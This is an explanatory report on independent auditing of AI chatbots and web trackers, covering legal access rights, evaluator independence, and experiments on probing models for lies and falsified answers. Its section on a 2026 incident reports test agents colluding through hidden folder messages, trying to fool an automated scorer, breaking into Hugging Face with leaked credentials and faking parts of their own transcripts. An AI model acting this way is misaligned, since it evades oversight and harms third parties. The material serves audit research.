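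A realistic account helps if the company's systems are looking for testers, but it does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because the model responds to the conversation. An implausible story can still look like a test when it comes from an ordinary home internet connection. A natural question sent 3,000 times from one account may not look like a test to the model, but it will be obvious to the company. Testers therefore have to disguise the account and the content separately. They can also send the same questions from an account that the company knows belongs to testers and from one that it doesn't, and compare the results. A consistent difference would be a warning sign, although a company that deliberately falsifies its answers to auditors would be harder to catch.

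With data donation, researchers don't have to pose as users, because real users agree to hand over records of what happened to them. The two browser studies show the drawbacks. Zeber and colleagues recorded the natural browsing of 52,000 people, but the records were too sensitive for Mozilla to publish in full, and the volunteers were English-language Firefox users who had already been sharing data for at least six months. Annamalai and colleagues protected their participants by recording only visits to assigned sites, so their study did not capture natural browsing.

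The trade-off would be harsher for chatbots, because people tell them about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Donors could delete those conversations before sharing the rest, but a researcher studying medical advice would then lose the ones they need. People might also be more likely to donate after a bad experience, which would make the failure rate look too high. A single donated conversation also can't show how often the chatbot would fail on the same question.

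Donated conversations are probably more useful as a source of questions. They contain the spelling mistakes, missing details and changes of subject that testers' own questions tend not to have. A tester can remove the personal details and ask the app each question 20 times to estimate how often it fails on something a person really asked. Realistic wording should also make the test harder for the model to detect.

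Testers can study public outputs without recruiting volunteers or disguising their tests. When researchers counted the images that Grok had already posted on X, they were studying responses to requests that real users had made for their own reasons, so Grok could not have been reacting to a test. Testers can also check their own results against such a collection. If an image generator refuses 90% of a tester's requests to undress someone, but its public account is full of such pictures, the tester's requests or account probably differ from those of real users in a way that affects the results.

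The check covers only what a product does in public. It would have missed the explicit images that AI Forensics found Grok producing on its own website and app. Most chatbots have no public feed, so their testers have nothing comparable to check against.

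## Who is allowed to run the test

X's terms forbade automated collection of even Grok's public images without its written consent, and the ban became part of a legal dispute between X and the European Union. Researchers who measured web tracking rarely faced a restriction like this. A news site sends its pages to anyone who requests them, and the tracking cookie arrives with the pages on the researcher's own machine. The site's owner can try to block the crawler, but can't cut off access by closing an account because the researcher doesn't need one.

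### American computer-misuse law

Researchers in the United States did have one serious worry, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. For years, prosecutors and companies argued that this could include breaking a website's terms of use, which often ban automated visits or false profiles. On that reading, a site could make an unwelcome audit a federal crime by adding a sentence to its terms.

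Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether job sites treat candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create accounts for fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and joined a lawsuit against the government to establish that this would not be a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms does not in itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

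A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act for the whole country in a case unrelated to research. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, which he had permission to use, but not for that purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held by six votes to three that people exceed their authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden reason. The Court left open whether a written policy can put something off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

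A researcher who only loads public pages now faces little risk under this law, but can still be sued for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal appeals court in California found that collecting pages open to everyone probably doesn't violate the Act. hiQ, which won on this point, later accepted a $500,000 judgment in favour of LinkedIn after the trial court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

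The risk is greater for someone who has lost an account. In 2016 the same appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A chatbot tester who opens a second account after a suspension may therefore risk liability under the Act.

### Accounts that a company can close

Most prominent AI products require an account, and their answers are private. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this gives developers more control over who examines their products than developers of earlier technologies had. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Arvind Narayanan, one of the paper's 23 authors, had helped run Princeton's crawl of a million websites, which didn't require an account on any of them.

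To open an account, the tester has to accept terms that usually forbid attempts to obtain harmful output, but safety tests often consist of such attempts. Automated filters may flag the requests, and after enough flags the company can close the account. If a laboratory shares one developer account, its other projects may then lose access too. The company can also recognise a replacement account by its payment card or phone number. Message limits can slow testing even on an account in good standing. If an app allows 40 messages every three hours, a test of 3,000 questions takes more than nine days.

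Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author, lost his Midjourney account while testing whether the image generator reproduced scenes from films.

They also describe researchers who chose milder tests than they thought necessary or shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the fear exists but not how common it is.

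### A promise not to punish testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. It could do this by letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise testers' accounts, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

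Companies reasonably worry about misuse. Someone who asks an image generator 300 times to undress a person in a photograph may be measuring its failure rate or may want the pictures, and the requests can be identical. If anyone could avoid suspension by claiming to be a researcher, abusers would do so too. Authorisation by a university largely solves this, but the company then learns which accounts belong to testers and could treat them differently. If testers instead appeal after being suspended, their identity stays hidden for longer, but the test stops during the appeal. Appeals are probably better for outside audits, provided the company answers quickly.

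The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the nearest thing to this proposal that large companies have accepted. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as leaving users' private data alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and the promise not to retaliate seems to cover evaluators whom a company has admitted, which would protect invited auditors more than outsiders testing through an ordinary subscription.

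In the United States, researchers asked the Copyright Office to exempt this kind of AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Office declined in October 2024, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

Some tests need legal authority as well as the company's permission. In Britain, a tester who checks whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images commits an offence if the model produces them. The government proposed an amendment in November 2025 that would let authorised bodies run such tests.

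### Europe's right to public data

EU law entitles researchers to some data whether or not the company wants to share it, but only from certain services. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers access to data already public on the service. The research must contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Verfassungsblog (2025) recounts that lawmakers drafted the rule after several platforms had attacked researchers or cut back their own transparency tools. The cutbacks continued in 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

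Under this rule, the platform decides on each application for public data, while "vetted researchers" who want internal data apply through a regulator. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that applicants for public data need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, but they must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data.

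The right applies to a chatbot only where its output is public on a service the Act covers. Grok's replies on X qualify, and so do posts that advertise AI tools. In June 2025 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help it find accounts promoting "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. X refused, saying the group had not shown a connection to systemic risks. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X rejected many other applications in the same wording and never answered the group's complaints. Apple and Google gave access to their app store data fairly easily. Marsh leads the group's technical research, so this is one party's account. The refusal came half a year before Grok's undressing images caused a scandal.

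OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for a very large search engine. But even if a chatbot counts as one, Article 40(12) gives researchers no right to other people's private conversations, because those are not public data. It also doesn't explicitly require a company to let researchers send thousands of questions of their own.

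### X and the €120 million fine

Until 2023, Twitter (now X) gave thousands of academics free access to its posts through an API. After Elon Musk bought the company, it ended the programme and directed researchers to its paid commercial plans.

| Access | Price | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's academic programme, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| X "Basic" | $100 a month | 10,000 |
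| X "Pro" | $5,000 a month | 1 million |
| X's programme for EU research, from November 2023 | Free, if X approved | 1 million, for about six months |

The European Commission (2026) describes the effects in its decision against X. Between April and November 2023, more than a hundred research projects stopped or were cancelled. Article 40(12) began to apply to X that August, but X published no application form until 9 November. Researchers sent 143 applications by the end of the year, and X approved none before 26 January 2024. By 8 May it had given access to 12 researchers. X named only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.

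A random sample of 10,000 posts would measure a common behaviour on X to within about one percentage point. The total number of posts hardly affects that precision, as with the counts of Grok's images. This weakens the Commission's argument that 10,000 posts a month is too few, which rested partly on X carrying several hundred million posts a day. The better objection is that many harms are rare. If one post in 100,000 advertises a nudify app, a random 10,000 will probably include none, while a million will include about ten. A keyword search would find more, but only those that use the words the researcher thought of.

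X's terms also banned scraping, which means using software to collect data from the pages themselves. The Commission objected that researchers need scraping to study how X recommends posts and to check whether the API's data is complete. University ethics boards were also reluctant to approve projects that would break a platform's terms.

X replied that the law was unclear and that the Commission had not issued the detailed rules the Act called for. It argued that a lax approach could help businesses or hostile governments exploit users' data under the pretext of research. It also said that researchers could have written to a general email address before the form existed. The Commission answered that X had never told researchers they could use the address for this. The worry about hostile governments is legitimate, but Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under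 the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X was selling the same data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first penalty under the Act. Marsh and Seiling attribute €40 million of that to violations over researchers' access. The rest was for X's blue checkmarks, which the Commission found deceptive, and its inadequate public archive of advertisements. On access, the Commission found against X on nearly every point except the six-month limit. It also held that researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking X first.

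In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, provide the data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Before accepting the plan, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account.

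The plan removes a contractual ban, but Bekavac and Palmieri note that it doesn't stop X from blocking scrapers by technical means. They also show why an official API can't replace scraping. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they used invented accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users, then requested the same posts from each company's research API. Instagram's limits on which accounts count as public excluded 49% of the posts. TikTok's API supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok sends to a browser. Many of the missing pieces recorded the platforms' own decisions, such as moderation labels and labels for AI-generated content.

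X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory and held Musk and separate American companies responsible for a service they don't provide. The Commission had addressed its decision to X's European company, two parent companies and Musk. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, traces this approach to EU competition law, which presumes that a company controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. The Commission told reporters it had "a solid case", according to Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

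The American objections concern who must pay, and the court could accept them without deciding what researchers may collect. But Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies* that X's own appeal, if successful, could change the duties researchers now rely on, and reports that a coalition of researchers has also asked to intervene.

Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to its public data for a study of Hungary's elections. X had called the group "an activist organization with political objectives", but the court held that this didn't disqualify it. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who were on the winning side, write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the ruling lets researchers enforce Article 40(12) directly and in their own country. The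 ruling doesn't bind other German courts. The group had lost an earlier case partly because it waited too long to sue, so a researcher who spends months negotiating with a platform may lose the chance of an urgent order.

### Lawsuits and sanctions

A group that gets the data can still be sued for publishing what it finds. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which later counted Grok's sexualised images. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of its terms, used another organisation's login to get more data, and selected the results to scare advertisers away from X, costing it tens of millions of dollars. CCDH said that X was trying to silence criticism. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed.

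The main dispute in X's lawsuit against Media Matters, an American media watchdog, was whether the test resembled real use. In November 2023 the group published screenshots of major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X said that Media Matters had followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the page until these pairings appeared, and that hardly any real user had seen them. Media Matters stood by its report. Both accounts could be true, because the screenshots can show that X allowed such pairings without showing that they were common. A judge in Texas let the case proceed in 2024. A group is easier to defend if it states plainly how it obtained its examples, though it still has to pay legal fees.

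Governments have applied pressure too. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and two leaders of the German group HateAid. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American views. The groups called this an attempt to silence them, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Ahmed, who lives in the United States. A month later the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the X decision and presented it as evidence of European censorship. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the committee has also published documents naming European disinformation researchers.

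### Who pays, and who decides

A legal right to test is of little use to a group that can't afford to. Web tracking research was cheap enough for a small university team with a desktop computer. With chatbots, labour may cost more than access, as it probably did in the EBU's study, which used free products but needed 271 journalists. Outside groups have to fund this work from grants, their own budgets or, like webXray, customers who may want violations found.

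Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that money alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. Independent evaluators must be able to judge and publish freely, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep their work going over time. Their framework therefore separates control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. They apply it to twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, five of which appear below.

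| Project | Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents | Shared | Other countries' institutes | Minimal |
| Uhura, a test of models in African languages | African researchers | AI companies, partly through free credits | Partial |
| InkubaLM, a South African language model | African researchers | Shared, with free Microsoft computing | Partial |
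| Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests in Uganda | African researchers | Sunbird, with a foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti, a South African language project | African researchers | The researchers | High |

No project that controlled only the design rated above "partial". Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but company credits as only partly so. That seems fair for a single test, because a foundation rarely makes the product being tested. But a foundation can also decline to renew a grant, and all twelve projects ran on temporary resources. Without lasting funds, a tester who publishes a critical result can't check whether the next version of the product is better.

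SAfriSenti shows that a high rating needn't be expensive. Its team had no outside funding and used university hardware and some rented computing, but they relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited the dataset's size.

Government testers also divide the work unevenly. In the international test of agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. Canada has no documented model runs in any of the network's three published exercises either, so national income can't fully explain the division. It is unclear from the records whether either country chose its role. The countries that led the test supplied the scoring software, and its automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could check the Kiswahili answers, but others controlled the scoring system.

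## What outside tests cannot reach

Money, a working account and legal protection don't help a tester whose evidence is on someone else's computer. A browser log can't show what tracker.com does with a visitor's identifier. In ordinary tracking it does show which company received the identifier, but websites can now hide that too.

### Tracking through the website's own server

Normally the visitor's browser sends details of the visit directly to tracker.com. In server-side tracking, the browser sends the same details to an address on the site's own domain, such as data.news.com, and a server there passes them on to tracker.com. A crawler that controls only the browser can't record this second transfer, because it happens between servers. Ad blockers' lists don't detect it either, because the browser never contacts an address on the list.

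Google supplies software for moving measurement and advertising code off a website and into a "secure server container". *Bring performance and privacy together with Server-Side Tagging*, published by Google, recommends doing this so that pages load faster and the business can restrict access to its customers' information. This can improve privacy, since the server can remove details before it forwards the rest. But an outside tester can't distinguish a server that removes the visitor's identifier from one that forwards everything.

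*The Devil is in the Details* (2024) compares crawls made two years apart, before and after the technique appeared. The older crawl recorded trackers while they were still visible, which made it possible to identify those that had since been hidden. The paper reports that 389 of 7,367 websites (about 5%) tracked users behind a cloaked domain, an address that disguises who is collecting the data, and that 28 sites did server-side tracking as a first party. The method probably undercounts, because a site that used server-side tracking from the start has no earlier, visible tracker to compare.

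*SST-Guard* (2026) detects the server-side version of Google Analytics, the most widely used third-party tracking service, without needing an older crawl. Site owners can change the address that receives the data and disguise the message, but the usual set-ups still leave traces of Google Analytics in the browser, including its cookies, identifiers and descriptions of what the visitor did. SST-Guard looks for those values and checks whether the browser sends them to any address. A site that wrote its own collection code could probably avoid leaving these traces. Even when the tool is right, the browser shows only the first place the data is sent.

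### What a customer can't query

Most chatbots have always run nearly everything on the company's servers, as websites are starting to do. If a tester gets a model to recite a page of a novel, that is good evidence that the page was in its training data, but the page may have been there even if the model doesn't recite it. Companies also run internal models that customers can't reach, and may turn off some safeguards for their own experiments. A customer can't find out what happens when a monitoring system fails, or when thousands of the company's agents run at once.

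Some behaviour is too rare for a tester to find, even though a customer could in principle trigger it. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something dangerous no more than once in 10 million conversations, a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure, which would cost $300,000 at one cent each. Concealed behaviour can be even harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when a message contains a particular eight-word phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly never type it. Evaluation awareness could also hide misbehaviour, if a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test.

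### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that any set of test questions covers a tiny part of what users might type, and that answers alone give little basis for predicting how a system will respond to the rest. An auditor with only black-box access also cannot study a system's parts separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, anyone who gets past the filter may get the answer.

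Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its intermediate calculations. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, while an outsider has to guess. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse. They also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, documentation and the company's own test results. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or in a secure room on the company's premises.

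The case for giving auditors access to a model's weights is strongest when the claim is that a system is safe. An outsider can prove that a chatbot is able to produce instructions for a nerve agent by getting it to do so, without seeing the weights. But if 3,000 attempts fail, the outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or another attempt would have worked.

### Measuring what access is worth

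In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much inside access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the number of queries, the probe's size (their measure of computing power) and how much of the audited model it could see.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the ones between input and output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

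**Unfairness.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data to give yes-or-no answers. Each took five inputs, one of which indicated group membership. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' average results using between 4 and 100 queries. If a lender's classifier approved 60% of men and 45% of women, for example, the gap would be 0.15. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the answers. An auditor who could send thousands of queries might not need a probe and could simply compare the two averages.

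A dishonest developer can **falsify an answer** by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender asked about a woman it rejects could return the result for a similar applicant it accepts. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitutes that would be hard to detect. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

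With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The numerical score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. That layer probably keeps the most information about what the model was actually given. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

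Internal access was therefore decisive, but even with these gains the average score was only about 0.69. That average includes tests with very few queries, but it is far from reliable detection. A company could also falsify the internal data it hands over, although Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. The experiment did not test the remedy available to outsiders, which is to compare answers from recognised and unrecognised accounts.

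The experiment on lies used four open-weight language models, which anyone can download, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They had between 24 and 72 billion parameters. The data came from an existing collection in which a user asks whether a statement is true and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

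| Average score for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer given to the probe, the one nearest the output. It added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers continued to help, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

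The researchers then tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model claiming not to know something after the user has revealed a harmful purpose. With all the layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the Llama probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. If so, the probes would be of little use against a commercial model that deceives users without being told to, which is the case an auditor would most want to catch.

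These experiments can't show how much access an audit of a commercial chatbot needs. A classifier with five inputs and three hidden layers is far simpler than a chatbot, and the four language models are smaller and older than today's leading products. The researchers also trained the probes on examples they had already labelled as honest or false, and an auditor starting work at a company has no such examples from its model.

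The experiments also tested only part of the access Casper and colleagues ask for. The probes could read hidden layers, but nobody retrained the language models to uncover hidden abilities or looked through their training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game that tested deeper access. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had hidden in it, and a team limited to the API did not. This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument only weakly, since it rests on one team's failure. For measuring unfairness, though, an auditor would do better to negotiate for more queries than for access to internals.

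### Four levels of invited audit

Outsiders can't obtain the weights of a closed model or interview its developers unless the company agrees, so work that depends on either requires an invited audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose rules for such audits at the companies with the most advanced models. The more confidence an audit is meant to provide, the more access auditors would get to model internals, training records, records of management decisions, and interviews with staff. The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels".

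| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, proposed as a minimum for advanced AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and procedures, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
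| 4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Even a level 2 audit can't rule out serious deception, so readers still have to trust the company to some extent. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for AI companies, so they have experience of doing audits and also stand to gain from demand for them.

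*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by the American non-profit METR, proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could cause serious harm without being caught. A chatbot subscription doesn't give an auditor the access needed to study either.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so no customer could have tested it beforehand. OpenAI had far more access than any auditor, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the breach until a week later.

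The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a store of software packages and found that they could leave messages in it by creating folders.

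About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and they aimed to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, apparently looking for clues about the scorer. Roughly 700 agents took part.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed on seven questions:

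1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

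The access was generous within those limits. The three researchers received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the material. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves or query the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

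During their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If they had left after two days, as planned, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's initial selection.

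Even with inside access, the evidence was less reliable than a cookie log. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record, showing one command while they ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attacking agents had used. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have.

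OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the prototype was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

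METR's investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but a reader can't tell which passages they would have written differently without that pressure.

The investigation was probably still worth having on these terms. Without it, the public would have had to rely largely on OpenAI for an account of how the agents reasoned and collaborated. One part of the account has outside support: Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. But readers can't determine from the report whether OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, though in an advisory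 role.

The law also didn't require OpenAI to invite anyone. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach didn't even trigger California's reporting rules for AI incidents, which cover only a narrow set of harms. The European Commission's inspection powers could make such visits depend less on an invitation.

### Trade secrets and the right to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

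The companies fear that evaluators who work inside their offices could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The worry is reasonable because a competitor could save months by learning how a model was trained. The measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Observers might protect secrets but also make employees less willing to speak openly.

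A harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. The redacted context about OpenAI's prototype may be an example. Details of how OpenAI trained the prototype could help a competitor, but they could also help an investigator judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes both companies' replies to the report. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports, usually removes only secret details, and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. New firms may well make more mistakes, but they are also likely to have the least power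 to resist a company's changes. A right to correct errors would deal with the mistakes without giving the company a veto.

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Somebody other than the company's managers and the auditor could then check whether a redaction protected a secret or hid a problem. A company could still choose its auditor. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, while promising "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI.

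## What regulators did with the findings on tracking

Outside testers can publish findings, but only a regulator or a court can impose a fine, and regulators rarely explain how a case began. A penalty that follows a study may not have resulted from it, because the regulator may already have been investigating or may have acted on a customer's complaint. A legal document that mentions the finding is good evidence that the study influenced the case. Dates alone are weak evidence of this, though they show how long a penalty took.

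| Outside finding | Outcome | Delay | What links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's apps on Google Play, April 2018 | New Mexico's settlement with Google, December 2021 | 3 years 8 months | The state's complaint cited the study, and the judge considered Google's reaction to the researchers |
| Drug-discount service GoodRx, February 2020 | US federal penalty, February 2023 | Almost 3 years | The regulator mentioned the exposure when it announced the case |
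| Vanity Fair's French website, December 2019 | French fine, November 2025 | Almost 6 years | A privacy group's complaint began the case |
| Google and Safari, February 2012 | US federal penalty, August 2012 | 6 months | Disputed |
| Hospital websites, June 2022 | New York's settlement with one hospital, December 2023 | 18 months | Mainly timing |
| Meta and Yandex on Android, June 2025 | Both companies stopped; no known penalty | Hours, for Meta | Meta said it acted on the concerns raised |

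### Google and Safari's cookie blocking

In 2012 Safari blocked most third-party cookies by default, but it let a third party store a cookie if the visitor submitted a form to it. Once a company had one cookie in the browser, it could store more. Web Policy's *Safari Trackers* (2012), a blog post by the Stanford graduate student Jonathan Mayer, showed that four advertising companies were exploiting these exceptions. Their code created an invisible form and submitted it without any action by the visitor.

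Google used the form to store a short-lived cookie that recorded whether the person viewing an advertisement was logged in to a Google account. The cookie came from doubleclick.net, the address of Google's advertising service, so Safari then accepted the long-lasting advertising cookie from the same address. Mayer sent Google's server 400 browser names to confirm that it treated Safari differently. In a crawl of 500 popular homepages, 39 contained Google's login-checking code.

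Mayer published the findings on 17 February 2012, alongside an article in the Wall Street Journal, and Google immediately disabled the practice, according to Stanford CIS's *FTC Dings Google $22.5M in Safari Cookie Flap*. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, announced that Google would pay $22.5 million. A federal court approved the penalty on 16 November (FTC, 2012).

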